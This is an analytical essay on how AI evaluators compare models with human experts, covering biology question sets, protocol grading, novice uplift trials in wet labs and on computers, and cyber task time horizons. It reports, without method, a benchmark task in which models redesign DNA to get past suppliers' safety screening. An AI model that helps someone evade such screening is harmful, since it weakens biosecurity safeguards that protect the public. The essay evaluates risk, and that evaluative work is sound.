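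An average across the whole test can also hide what specialists know about their own subject. Suppose a fifth of the questions cover a biologist's field, and she scores 60% on those and 32.5% on the rest, for an average of 38%. A model that scores 61% throughout is far ahead of her in other fields, such as plant genetics, but has almost no advantage in her own. This objection doesn't apply if the institute gave each expert only questions from their own field, as it may have done. But then the 38% is a specialist's score in their own subject, and the models' lead is more impressive than it looks.

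Scientists also ask each other for help. If three experts each had an independent 38% chance of knowing the answer to a question, there would be a 76% chance that at least one of them knew it, well above the best model's 61%. Real teams would do worse, because a question that defeats one expert tends to defeat the others, and because the team has to recognise the right answer when somebody offers it. Working together would still close some of the gap between the experts and the model. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen say that unhurried specialists with a search engine could represent the most that people can do, but the average score of people working alone can't really represent that, even if they all have enough time.

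### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test, built by SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks from AI, matched questions to each expert's speciality. Its 322 questions cover practical laboratory work, especially experiments that have gone wrong, and often include images. They usually present a list of statements, and the person or model has to pick all the correct ones and none of the others. According to Ho and Berg, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own sub-areas.

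So the experts scored low there because the questions are very hard, not because they fell outside the experts' field. Disagreement among experts may be another cause. Ho and Berg note that the questions are so specialised that they approach the limits of what experts agree on. When specialists disagree, an expert's mark partly measures agreement with whoever wrote the answer key. The same could be true of the institute's questions, in which case a model's higher score could mean that it is better at guessing what the question writers had in mind.

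In June 2025 the best published score on the test was 43.8%, by OpenAI's o3. That is a relative score of +98%, almost twice the average of experts in their own areas of expertise. Anthropic had described the test as saturated, meaning that it was no longer useful for distinguishing strong models, because its model had passed the expert average. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, because the leading model still got fewer than half the marks, which left plenty of room for improvement.

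Models have since improved. SecureBio tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and recorded 52.0%. OpenAI's next flagship, which reached its first customers in June 2026, scored about 54% in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the highest score SecureBio had measured up to then. That is about 144% above the experts' 22.1%. This lead is much larger than the 60% in biology mostly because the expert baseline is lower. The model scored lower on this test than the best model did on the institute's questions.

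SecureBio also publishes comparisons with each individual expert, which the institute does not. GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model to outscore every specialist who took the virology test, and the second from any company, after Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. o3 therefore hadn't outscored them all, even though its score was nearly double the average expert's. This is direct evidence that a model can score far above the expert average and still score below some experts, and the 60% lead in the institute's biology results is smaller than o3's was. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had outscored every individual expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests.

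The comparison with the best expert can also mislead, because SecureBio often gave its specialists only some of the questions, and a person who answers few questions can score very high or very low by luck. On another SecureBio test, which covers rare biological knowledge, the only expert GPT-5.5 failed to beat had answered just two questions. Some of the experts who outscored o3 may also have been lucky. To claim that a model beats the best human, an evaluator needs that human to answer most of the questions.

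Evaluators also use margins of error to mean different things. The institute's margins reflect the choice of questions. SecureBio gives GPT-5.5's virology score as 52.0% ± 0.3%. For ±0.3 to be a margin of the institute's kind, all 322 questions would have to be almost equally difficult for the model, so it must instead describe how much the score varied when SecureBio reran the test. Ten runs of the same questions can agree closely without showing how the model would do on different questions.

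Reed and colleagues found that in 2025 Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the virology test but left out the experts' score, while Anthropic and OpenAI gave the experts' score without confidence intervals. Readers needed both to tell whether a model was clearly ahead of the experts, and none of the three companies gave both. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions.

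### From the chart to the headline

The Trends Report makes stronger claims about biology and chemistry as the text gets shorter. The chart of question scores is quite precise, with the experts' actual marks in the legend and a title that limits the claim to "QA (Question-Answer) tests". In the summary, AISI writes that models have far surpassed PhD-level experts "on some domain-specific expertise", which is vaguer, though "some" still limits the claim. In a later heading, AISI drops this qualification and describes models' knowledge of the two subjects as "well beyond PhD-level expertise".

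"Expertise" covers much more than a written test can measure. A doctorate in biology involves years of choosing problems, handling equipment and noticing when a result looks wrong. The question sets measure only the part of this that a person can explain to a stranger in a few hundred words. Elsewhere AISI lists "lab-based troubleshooting" among the things that models now do better than PhD-level experts. The score behind that claim comes from written questions about experiments that went wrong, and neither the experts nor the models did any laboratory work for it.

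The blog post on the five key findings makes the strongest claim. Its heading is "AI models have far surpassed PhD-level expertise in chemistry and biology", without the word "some" or any mention of a test. A few sentences into the text, AISI says that frontier models have far surpassed PhD-level expertise "in biology, with chemistry fast catching up", which contradicts the heading on chemistry. The post also has the best caveat of any of these texts, that "knowledge alone is far from sufficient" for a model to match the laboratory support that PhD researchers give. People who saw only the heading, for instance on social media, would have missed this caveat.

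The same post is inconsistent about the baseline. AISI writes that biology PhD holders score "an average of 40-50%" on the biology questions, but the chart caption gives their score as 38%. The Trends Report probably explains the discrepancy. It uses the 40–50% range for PhD holders on both question sets together, and 38% and 48% fit that range with generous rounding. AISI seems to have applied the range to biology alone when shortening the passage for the post. If the biologists had really averaged between 40% and 50%, a model scoring 61% would be ahead by 22% to 52%, and the 60% headline would be wrong.

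The UK government's press release is more careful on this point than the institute's own blog. It announced that systems were "outperforming PhD-level researchers on scientific knowledge tests", which restricts the claim to tests. It also stated that the results came from controlled tests and were not an assessment of real-world AI risks. However, "researchers" suggests working scientists, whereas the baseline group could include people with several years in biosecurity policy. The cyber section also described a task that typically requires over ten years of experience as requiring "up to 10 years", which makes the model's achievement sound smaller than the one the institute reported.

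News coverage that day didn't just repeat the strongest version of the claim. MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025), from a news service that covers regulation, stayed close to the wording of the institute's summary and kept its qualifier, reporting that models had far surpassed PhD-level experts "in aspects of chemistry and biology". Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* instead reported that models were proving "significantly more helpful than PhD-level experts" at troubleshooting experiments.

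Nobody in this comparison took the written advice back to a failing experiment to see whether it worked. A score almost 90% higher therefore doesn't show that the advice was "more helpful" to anyone, though the phrase is a natural one and AISI invites it by describing the same result as better "troubleshooting support". (Transformer also reported that AI made non-experts almost five times more likely to write a workable protocol, which misreads an odds ratio from a separate study.) To find out whether such answers improve people's laboratory work, the institute had to test people.

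## Whether expert-level answers help someone do the work

Experiments on people take weeks and cost a lot, so the institute also wanted a cheaper test that would predict their results. *Long-Form Tasks*, a method post from autumn 2024 by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, describes the protocol task, a compromise between an uplift study and a set of short questions. They regard the uplift study as the gold standard, but developers release models faster than anyone can run such studies. Short questions are quick to run, but a model can answer them well without being able to plan a long piece of work and explain it to someone else.

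### How the institute marks a protocol

The institute gives the model a broad goal and asks it to write the steps a person would take to reach it. A good answer is more than 3,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), about ten times the length of an answer in the question sets, and an expert would need several hours to write it. The institute lets the model improve its draft in response to stock follow-up questions or criticism from a second copy of the same model. It also varies whether the model can consult nothing, the web, or a set of research papers chosen by an expert.

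Specialists write the marking scheme, which runs from 0 to 10. Each score adds its own requirements to those for all lower scores. The grader works upwards, stops at the first requirement that the protocol doesn't meet, and awards the highest score it has reached. It grades each protocol ten times, and the institute takes the median. Pencharz and colleagues intend the score to track the chance that the protocol would work if somebody followed it as written, with 10 meaning near certainty. The institute calls a protocol feasible if it scores 5 or more.

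Because the grader stops at the first gap, two protocols with the same early omission both score 2, even if one would otherwise have scored 3 and the other 8. The institute therefore also counts partial credits, for which the grader goes through all the requirements and gives one to four points for each. A specialist could probably repair a protocol with a low score and many partial credits quickly, but a beginner would follow it and fail.

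In the institute's published example, the model has to explain how to genetically modify petunias to resist a pesticide without letting the change spread to other plants through pollen. The grader judged 86% of the protocols by OpenAI's o1-preview feasible, and 61% of those by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came second. Human experts then re-marked a small sample of the protocols that the grader had called feasible, and downgraded more than 70% of them. The protocols often specified a generic version of one component where the marking scheme required a particular one by name. The experts applied this requirement strictly, while the grader was more lenient.

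The institute normally samples five protocols per task, too few to estimate the grader's error rate precisely. Four downgrades out of five, for example, would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 30% to almost 100%. Even at 30%, o1-preview's 86% would fall to about 60% if each downgrade took a protocol below 5. The re-marking also covered only protocols that had passed, so it could detect lenient grading but not harsh grading. Pencharz and colleagues acknowledge that, as with the question sets, a valid method missing from the scheme gets a low mark.

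The grader may not have been wrong about the petunias, either. Pencharz and colleagues ask whether naming the component makes a protocol any more likely to work. A plant scientist might leave the name out too, since a colleague would know which one to use. To find out, the institute would have to mark protocols written by specialists. Pencharz and colleagues say their analysis would benefit from such an expert baseline. If experts writing for other experts averaged 4, a model that scored 6 might have beaten them only by spelling out what they took for granted, which would help a beginner but not a colleague.

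By December 2025 the institute had some kind of expert baseline, because the opening chart of the Trends Report compares scores on three protocol tasks, in bacteriology, virology and chemistry, with a line for the experts. AISI doesn't say how many experts wrote protocols, how long they had, or whether the same graders marked them. These details matter more here than for the question sets because a proper protocol takes hours to write. An expert on a fixed fee has an incentive to write a short one, which would lose marks under the marking scheme.

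AISI also doesn't say how many protocols it tried in a wet lab (a laboratory where people handle chemicals and living material), how it chose them, or who carried them out. Experienced scientists often correct small errors in a protocol without thinking about it. If they did the work, the checks are good evidence that trained people can succeed with a model's protocol, but weaker evidence that a novice could follow it.

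Pencharz and colleagues expected protocol scores to help predict the results of uplift studies in which people submit written work. They were unsure whether the scores would predict anything about laboratory work, where people have to work out why experiments fail.

### What 4.7 times the odds means

The Trends Report has one number for how much models help people in biology, and it comes from a study of written work. Non-experts wrote protocols for a virology procedure, some with frontier models and some with only the internet. According to AISI, those with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol. The confidence interval is 2.8 to 7.9, so it is fairly safe to say that the models helped. How much they helped is harder to work out, because odds are not the same as chances:

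odds = chance of success ÷ chance of failure

Suppose that 20% of the internet group wrote a feasible protocol (an invented figure, since AISI doesn't publish the real one). Their odds of success would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of 1.175, or a 54% chance of success (1.175 ÷ 2.175). People with a model would then be 2.7 times as likely to succeed as people without one. At the ends of the interval, the success rate with a model would be about 41% and 66%.

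The same odds ratio gives a different answer for every starting point:

| Success rate with internet only (invented) | Success rate at 4.7 times the odds | How many times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9% | 4.4 |
| 5% | 20% | 4.0 |
| 20% | 54% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 |
| 80% | 95% | 1.2 |

Transformer's phrase "almost five times more likely" is nearly right if hardly anyone in the internet group succeeded, but impossible if half of them did, because five times 50% is 250%. Transformer also wrote that the institute had tested this ability in a real laboratory. AISI describes laboratory checks on selected protocols written by AI, but doesn't say that anybody tested the protocols the participants wrote.

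AISI also leaves out the number of participants, the time they had, which models they used and who judged the protocols. The most serious omission is the success rate, because a rise from 2% to 9% and a rise from 50% to 82% would worry a biosecurity official for different reasons.

A study of this kind is also hard to interpret if a model can write a feasible protocol by itself, because a participant then only has to paste in the task and hand in the reply. The group with models would do better almost automatically, and the result would reflect the model's ability more than what the person had learned. The study would still show that access to a model lets people obtain a document they couldn't have produced, but not whether they could use it.

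In AISI's internal studies, novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who interacted with the model more were more likely to succeed. The Trends Report contains no success rates, number of participants or description of the tasks, although AISI said in December 2025 that it aimed to make more of these results available.

It also gives no figure for novices who did the same tasks without a model. Without that figure, the fact that some novices succeeded with a model isn't evidence that the model helped them succeed, unless no novices succeed without one. The link between model use and success could also have other explanations. Keen participants probably ask more questions and also work harder at the bench, and people whose experiments are going well have more steps left to ask about. A trial that randomly assigns people to work with or without a model would provide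 the missing comparison, but it wouldn't rule out these other explanations, because participants would still decide how much to use the model.

### A randomised trial in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with no more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work, most of them undergraduates. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 at Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. One group of 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use language models before learning which group they were in.

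Participants received no biology lessons or protocols. For each of five tasks, they had a goal, a fully equipped laboratory and a stock list that included materials they didn't need. The tasks were to measure small volumes of liquid accurately, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a stand-in virus and measure RNA. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had submitted them. The main outcome was the share of each group that completed the cell, DNA and virus tasks, which Hong and colleagues call the core sequence.

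Five of the 76 people with only the internet completed it (6.6%), and so did four of the 77 with models (5.2%).

That result shows no sign of uplift, but with so few successes the trial could easily have missed some. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and a panel of specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 12% and 27%. At the rates that actually occurred, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the rate with models might be anywhere from about a quarter of the rate without them to about 2.6 times that rate.

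If models had multiplied the odds of finishing by 4.7, as the institute found for writing protocols, about 19 of the 77 people would have completed the core sequence instead of four. An effect at the bottom of the institute's interval would have produced about 13, which is just within the trial's upper limit. The two studies used different tasks and probably different models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that models help considerably less with finishing an experiment than with writing a protocol.

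Models seemed to help with parts of the work. In the task of keeping cells alive, 69% of the people with models succeeded, against 55% of those without. The gap could be chance (the p-value was 0.059), although it was wider among participants who attended nearly every session. People with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average. The group with models had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. Hong and colleagues also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that 21 of the steps were reached by more people with models than without.

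Because so few people had finished, they decided after the trial to pool all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that having an AI model makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance. The most likely reading is a modest benefit, though no benefit is still possible and a fivefold one is very unlikely.

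Hong and colleagues had expected the cell task to be difficult, since scientists traditionally learn sterile technique from a mentor, but 55% of the novices without a model managed it with a search engine and videos. This complicates AISI's remark that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have a model. AISI may have used much harder tasks, but until it describes them and reports a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the success was due to the model.

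Hong and colleagues also looked at whether people who used the models more were more likely to succeed. In the one task where enough people succeeded to test this, heavier users had 1.39 times the odds of success, but the interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73, so the difference was not significant. The estimate points the same way as the institute's and doesn't contradict it. The trial was probably too small to detect a moderate link, and the institute hasn't reported how strong the link was in its studies.

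The participants' records partly explain why the help was limited. Those with models used them heavily, averaging 23 prompts a day. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with models sent in their first request for materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense for skills that are easier to learn by watching than by reading. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to see them as less helpful, while those without grew more convinced that models would have helped them.

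The participants got a small benefit from the models in the lab, even though they were using models that had scored well above the expert baseline on tests. Hong and colleagues had chosen the models for their scores on biology benchmarks. One was OpenAI's o3, which had scored almost twice the average expert's mark on the Virology Capabilities Test.

Most of the trial used models from the first half of 2025, though, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Newer models have scored higher on the same virology test, and people have had another year of practice with chatbots. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as a worst-case estimate. But they also made the work easier than it would be outside the trial by supplying the laboratory and materials and splitting the work into separate tasks. Someone working alone would have to arrange all of that, with or without a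 model.

### Novices at a computer

Models help novices much more when the whole task can be done on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments on eight sets of biology problems. ("Dual-use" means useful for research and open to misuse, and "in silico" means on a computer.) Ten came from fields such as English and philosophy and worked for two months, alternating between tasks with models and tasks without. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one long coding or problem-solving task, with or without models. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

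The paper's summary describes novices with models as "4.16× more accurate" than those with only the internet, but 4.16 is an odds ratio (its interval is 2.63 to 6.87). Press reports made the same mistake with the institute's 4.7. Accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, which is about three and a half times as high, so novices with models still got more than four in five answers wrong.

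The benefit was nevertheless large enough to take novices past experts on some tests. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with only the internet scored 5.1%, novices with models scored 27.7%, and experts averaged 22.2%. On a similar test about human pathogens, the figures were 10.4%, 41.3% and 31.0%. Experts stayed ahead on a test of molecular biology, with 32.5% against 25.3% for novices with models. The conditions differed somewhat, since the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except AI and colleagues, whereas the novices had ample time. Much of the evidence on the knowledge tests also comes from the same ten people.

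Models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2%, about twice the score of novices who used them. On the pathogen test, models alone and novices with models scored about the same. Zhang and colleagues found that 83% of participants with models tried to verify what the models told them, and that people who deferred to the models more tended to score higher, perhaps because novices sometimes reject correct answers after checking them.

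In the laboratory trial, by contrast, participants who trusted the models on the DNA task often asked for the wrong materials. How far a novice should trust a model depends on whether it is right, which novices have trouble judging. Experts can make much better use of a model that is right 60% of the time, because they recognise many of its wrong answers.

Novices with models did beat the best model working alone on one test, a collection of very hard questions called *Humanity's Last Exam*, by 27.8% to 21.1%. However, the researchers stopped collecting data on that test early because some participants had found the questions online, so this exception is weak evidence.

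On another task, a virology design problem, models made no clear difference. People scored 58.2% without them and 53.4% with them. The researchers had given everyone the published paper that explained the method, and they suspect this meant participants had to read the right source rather than find it. Some refusals by the models and an accidental omission from the participants' instructions also make the result harder to interpret. If the researchers' explanation is right, models help novices in good part by finding the relevant knowledge, and the advantage shrinks when novices already have the right document. Similarly, in the petunia example, expert-chosen papers made a big difference to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's performance.

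Zhang and colleagues found clear uplift on on-screen tasks, while the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues left uplift in doubt. The two studies differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but both used models of roughly the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Zhang and colleagues describe whether their findings carry over to a physical laboratory as an urgent, open question.

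### Biologists against models on practical tasks

Expert baselines for practical work are slow to collect, because a single task can take a specialist hours. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) present one of the better documented examples in *ABC-Bench*. Most of them work at SecureBio, which also built the Virology Capabilities Test. The benchmark has three tasks, which people and models complete on a computer, mainly by writing code. They design short pieces of DNA that fit together into a longer one, redesign such pieces to get past the safety checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, and program a laboratory robot to join pieces together.

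The researchers recruited biologists with a doctorate or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of practical molecular biology and at least two years of programming. They checked CVs, paid $200 a task, allowed up to five hours for each, and used screenshots to make sure nobody consulted an AI. The experts worked 175 hours in total. The paper gives nearly all the information about human baselines that McCaslin and colleagues ask for in their reporting standard and that the Trends Report omits, so readers can see details that an average can hide.

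| Task | Number of experts | Experts' average | Range of models' averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing pieces of DNA | 12 | 33% | 70–100% |
| Getting past suppliers' checks | 13 | 22% | 39–78% |
| Programming the robot | 9 | 20% | 51–100% |

All the models beat the median expert on the tasks they attempted, but a model can do that and still score lower than many of the experts. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, scored 75% on designing DNA, more than twice the experts' average, which is a lead of about 127% by the formula behind the institute's charts. Yet Liu and colleagues place it at only the 58th percentile of the experts, which means five of the twelve did better.

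Those five must have earned nearly all the marks the twelve earned, so the other seven, including the median expert, can have scored only a few marks each. The average of 33% therefore describes neither the experts who could do the task nor the majority who could not. If the experts' scores on the institute's question sets were split in the same way, its relative scores would be just as misleading, and readers would have no way to know.

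Programming seems to have caused much of the experts' difficulty. Liu and colleagues corrected simple slips such as wrong indentation before marking, but counted errors in logic or biology. They concede that the coding format may have held the experts back, because a biologist would normally design these pieces of DNA with a dedicated tool or by hand. They also suspect that early feedback would have raised the scores, because some people spent too long on background reading and too little time checking their answers. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, a summary for general readers, identifies coding as the area where models most consistently outpaced the experts.

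Relative to the models, the experts did best on getting past the suppliers' checks. The other tasks rely on methods that anyone can look up, but this one has no published recipe, so people had to come up with their own approach. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 39% on it, against 22% for the experts, but was only at the 54th percentile. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78% and beat all thirteen experts. SecureBio thinks this task may be the more relevant measure for biosecurity.

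Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which are among the strongest models, have no score on this task because they refused it on every attempt, although Liu and colleagues had worded it to hide its purpose. Liu and colleagues leave refusals out of the averages. This is the right choice for measuring what models can do, but a user who met those refusals would have got no help.

Liu and colleagues also tested one task in a real laboratory. They asked o4-mini, an OpenAI model that had done well at programming the robot, to write the code for joining pieces of DNA with a commercial kit. A human assistant gave the model the manufacturer's instructions, photographs of the robot's workspace and the location of the materials, then ran the code. When the code failed to compile, the assistant pasted the error message back, and the model usually fixed the problem on the first try. The researchers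 sequenced the DNA and confirmed that all three attempts to join it had worked.

This success rate was higher than in the simulated version of the task. Liu and colleagues think this is because the model often failed to check its own work in the simulator, whereas in the laboratory it kept getting error messages until the code ran. There were only three successes, the assistant was part of the experiment's set-up rather than a novice in a trial, and no human expert did the same job for comparison. Still, the check shows that a good score on this task was not just an artefact of the simulator, at least for a single, well-documented step carried out by a robot. SecureBio says the findings do not indicate that AI has definitively lowered the threshold for developing biological weapons.

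### From the answer to the result

The robot had two advantages over the novices at Active Site. It needed no manual skill, and it produced error messages that the model could read. A novice whose cells have died gets no error message. The cause may be something he did several days earlier without knowing it, so he can't describe it to a model. A photograph might help, but 40% of the trial participants with access to models never uploaded an image.

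Question sets avoid this problem because whoever writes the question already knows which details matter, and the expert or model only has to supply the answer. The institute's novice-style questions partly correct for this, and its image tasks imitate a beginner who needs help with what is in front of him. But the person in the question has already noticed that something is wrong and chosen what to ask. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to do this, or to spot an incomplete answer and follow it up. Their results also fit a simpler explanation, that the participants hadn't had enough practice with the models, and the results can't separate the two explanations.

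Laboratory work also consists of many steps, and a person has to succeed at all of them. If three steps each have an independent 40% chance of success, someone completes all three 6.4% of the time. A model that makes success at each step 1.25 times as likely nearly doubles that, to 12.5%. If it improves only one step by that much, the total rises to 8%. Hong and colleagues saw a gain of about 1.25 times in growing cells. If that gain had carried through to the core sequence and nothing else had changed, about six people in 76 would have finished instead of five, a difference that no trial of that size could have detected.

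Such gains therefore help someone complete the work only if they cover the difficult steps. The results of AISI's own tests were consistent with the trial. Models equipped with suitable tools could look up the DNA sequences needed for a design, even from quite general instructions, but struggled to complete a whole design, for instance because they put the sequences in the wrong order. An expert could take over and finish the design, but a novice would be stuck, however good the model's earlier answers were.

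A score above the expert baseline is a reasonable sign that a model can supply knowledge people used to get from specialists, and screen-based studies confirm that novices can benefit from it. But the score is a poor guide to how many novices would complete an experiment. The most useful evidence the institute could publish on that question is the data from its own laboratory studies, including the results for novices who worked without a model.

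## Years of experience and hours of expert time as yardsticks in cyber testing

In cyber security, a model can do the whole job itself because the work takes place on a computer. A model that finds the flag has finished the task, and a program can confirm it, whereas the novices at Active Site could have good instructions and still kill their cells. The human side of the comparison is weaker because it rests mostly on estimates of the experience and hours a task should require, although by May 2026 the institute had timed some experts at work.

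### Four levels of experience

AISI defines its task difficulty levels in the glossary of the Trends Report, mostly by the kind of person who works at each level:

| Level | Experience | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Little or no knowledge of cyber security, but some technical skill | Data analyst, engineer |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years of professional experience and at least university-level security knowledge | Less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals |
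| Practitioner | 3–10 years of professional experience, or a specialism in one area | Ransomware developers, analysts who watch a company's network for attacks |
| Expert | At least 10 years, with deep knowledge of several areas of attack and defence | Veterans of the field |

A level describes the person who, in the institute's judgement, could solve the task, not a person who has.

The definitions also depend on more than years of experience. A ransomware developer with two years' experience can count as a practitioner because of his specialism, while someone who has spent fifteen years on a single kind of system has enough years to be an expert but lacks the breadth. Headlines report the number of years, which is shorthand for a fuller description.

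The years of experience that AISI attaches to each skill level vary. An apprentice has less than one year of experience in the Trends Report's milestones box, but one to three years in the glossary. Expert tasks typically need over ten years in the summary and at least ten in the glossary. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an AISI post from March 2026, describes them as needing "10 years' worth of experience". The UK government's press release uses "up to 10 years", which would describe a practitioner under the glossary's definitions. These differences are small, but the number of years is nearly all that a general reader learns about a task's difficulty.

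The levels only put tasks in order. Nothing in the method makes the step from apprentice to practitioner the same size as the step from practitioner to expert. Models went from apprentice-level tasks in 2023 to expert-level ones in 2025, but dividing the years of experience by the calendar years to get a rate of four or five years of experience per year is meaningless.

### What one expert-level success shows

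Even if an expert-level task is labelled correctly, completing it doesn't make a model as good as a professional with ten years' experience.

One reason is that a model can achieve a first success even if it rarely succeeds. Suppose the institute had 20 expert tasks and gave a model ten attempts at each (20 is an invented figure, and ten is the usual number of attempts in the Trends Report). A model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would have an 87% chance of solving at least one task at least once. The summary of the Trends Report states that a model had completed expert tasks but gives no success rate for them.

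According to AISI, the best models in December 2025 completed apprentice-level tasks, meaning those set for someone in their first few years of work, 50% of the time on average. A professional with ten years' experience would normally do much better, because people who can do expert work can nearly always do apprentice work too. Models, however, can solve a task near the top of the scale and fail several near the bottom.

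This happens because tasks can be hard for people for different reasons. Some need obscure knowledge that takes a person years to pick up but that a model may have seen in training. Others need patience, or a sense of when to abandon an approach. A label based on years of experience treats both kinds as equally difficult, though a model may find the first much easier. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) acknowledges that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily completes others that they find hard.

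Professionals also do much that capture-the-flag challenges can't test, such as deciding which systems are worth attacking or defending, explaining findings to clients, and noticing when a brief is wrong.

### From expert hours to a time horizon

Time has an advantage over years of experience, because the institute can measure it. A time horizon is the length of task, in expert working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The institute calculates it as follows:

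1. It gives each task in its "narrow" cyber suite an expert time. These are self-contained puzzles, such as working out what a program does from its compiled code or finding a weakness in a website.
2. It runs the model on each task several times and records how often it succeeds.
3. It fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the expert time. The curve normally slopes down, since models fail more often on longer tasks.
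4. It reads off the task length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, such as 50% or 80%.

The curve is a logistic one. In its common form,

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

where t is the expert time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Take an invented model with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a k of 1. It would succeed on 80% of 15-minute tasks, 67% of 30-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. If k were 2, the 80% horizon would be 30 minutes. A 50% horizon from one publication and an 80% horizon from another can't go side by side, and the institute has moved from the first to the second. The Trends Report charted the 50% horizon, while the post of May 2026 concentrates on 80%.

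AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if it is allowed 2.5 million tokens per task and the tasks resemble those in the suite. The estimate depends on both conditions, but people tend to leave them out when they repeat the figure.

To get a doubling time, the institute plots the horizons of the best models against their release dates and fits an exponential curve:

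horizon after m months = starting horizon × 2^(m ÷ doubling time)

### Where the expert hours come from

The cyber trend in the Trends Report used estimates of how long tasks would take human experts. By May 2026 the institute had timed experts on over a third of the tasks in the suite and still relied on estimates for the rest. The timings are an improvement because they record how long an expert actually took, whereas an estimate can be wrong without anybody finding out.

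Average completion times can make a hard task look short because they leave out experts who give up. If one expert finishes a task in two hours and two others give up after six, the average completion time is two hours. AISI doesn't say how it treats people who give up, how many experts it timed, or what experience they had. It does say that other experts might be faster or slower, and that it has only a few human timings for the six longest tasks, those of eight hours or more.

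The effect of errors in the expert times depends on the pattern of those errors. The table shows what the institute would report under two kinds of error, using an invented series of models whose true horizon doubles every eight months.

| Month | True horizon | Reported if every time is twice too long | Reported if the overestimate grows with task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 min | 20 min | 10 min |
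| 8 | 20 min | 40 min | 30 min |
| 16 | 40 min | 80 min | 90 min |
| 24 | 80 min | 160 min | 270 min |
| Doubling time | 8 months | 8 months | About 5 months |

If every time estimate is double the true value, every horizon is doubled too, but the doubling time is still correct because the error cancels out. In the last column, the estimators get 10-minute tasks right, but the ratio of their estimate to the true time grows by half each time the true length doubles. The final horizon is then more than three times its true value, and the reported horizon triples every eight months, which is equivalent to doubling about every five.

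Experts' estimates can also be too low. People often underestimate how long a big job will take, and if experts did so here, the horizons of the newest models would be too short and progress would look slower than it was. The institute could check this by comparing estimates with actual times on the tasks where it has both, and seeing whether the gap changes with task length. It has not published such a comparison.

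The institute says that progress has sped up. An error that grows steadily with task length could not by itself create that appearance, because it would distort the doubling time by the same amount throughout.

### From eight months to 4.7 and beyond

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber horizon doubled every eight months at both 50% and 80% success rates. It published the figure the next month in the Trends Report, where the main text called it an upper bound, so the true doubling time might be shorter. The report's summary and the government's press release did not mention that the figure was an upper bound.

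By February 2026 the institute's internal estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, for the 80% horizon. A horizon that doubles every eight months becomes 2.8 times as long in a year, and one that doubles every 4.7 months becomes 5.9 times as long. The chart in the Trends Report starts in early 2023, while the newer estimate starts in late 2024, when reasoning models (which work through a problem step by step before they answer) appeared. Both figures could be roughly right if growth was slower before late 2024 and faster afterwards.

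The institute then tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and reported in May 2026 that each was well above both trends. It said it could not tell whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

This is hard to settle with the suite, whose longest task takes an expert 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. Estimating where success falls off requires failures, and these models hardly failed. The data can show that their horizons are long but put almost no upper limit on them, and the error bars in the institute's chart extend far upwards.

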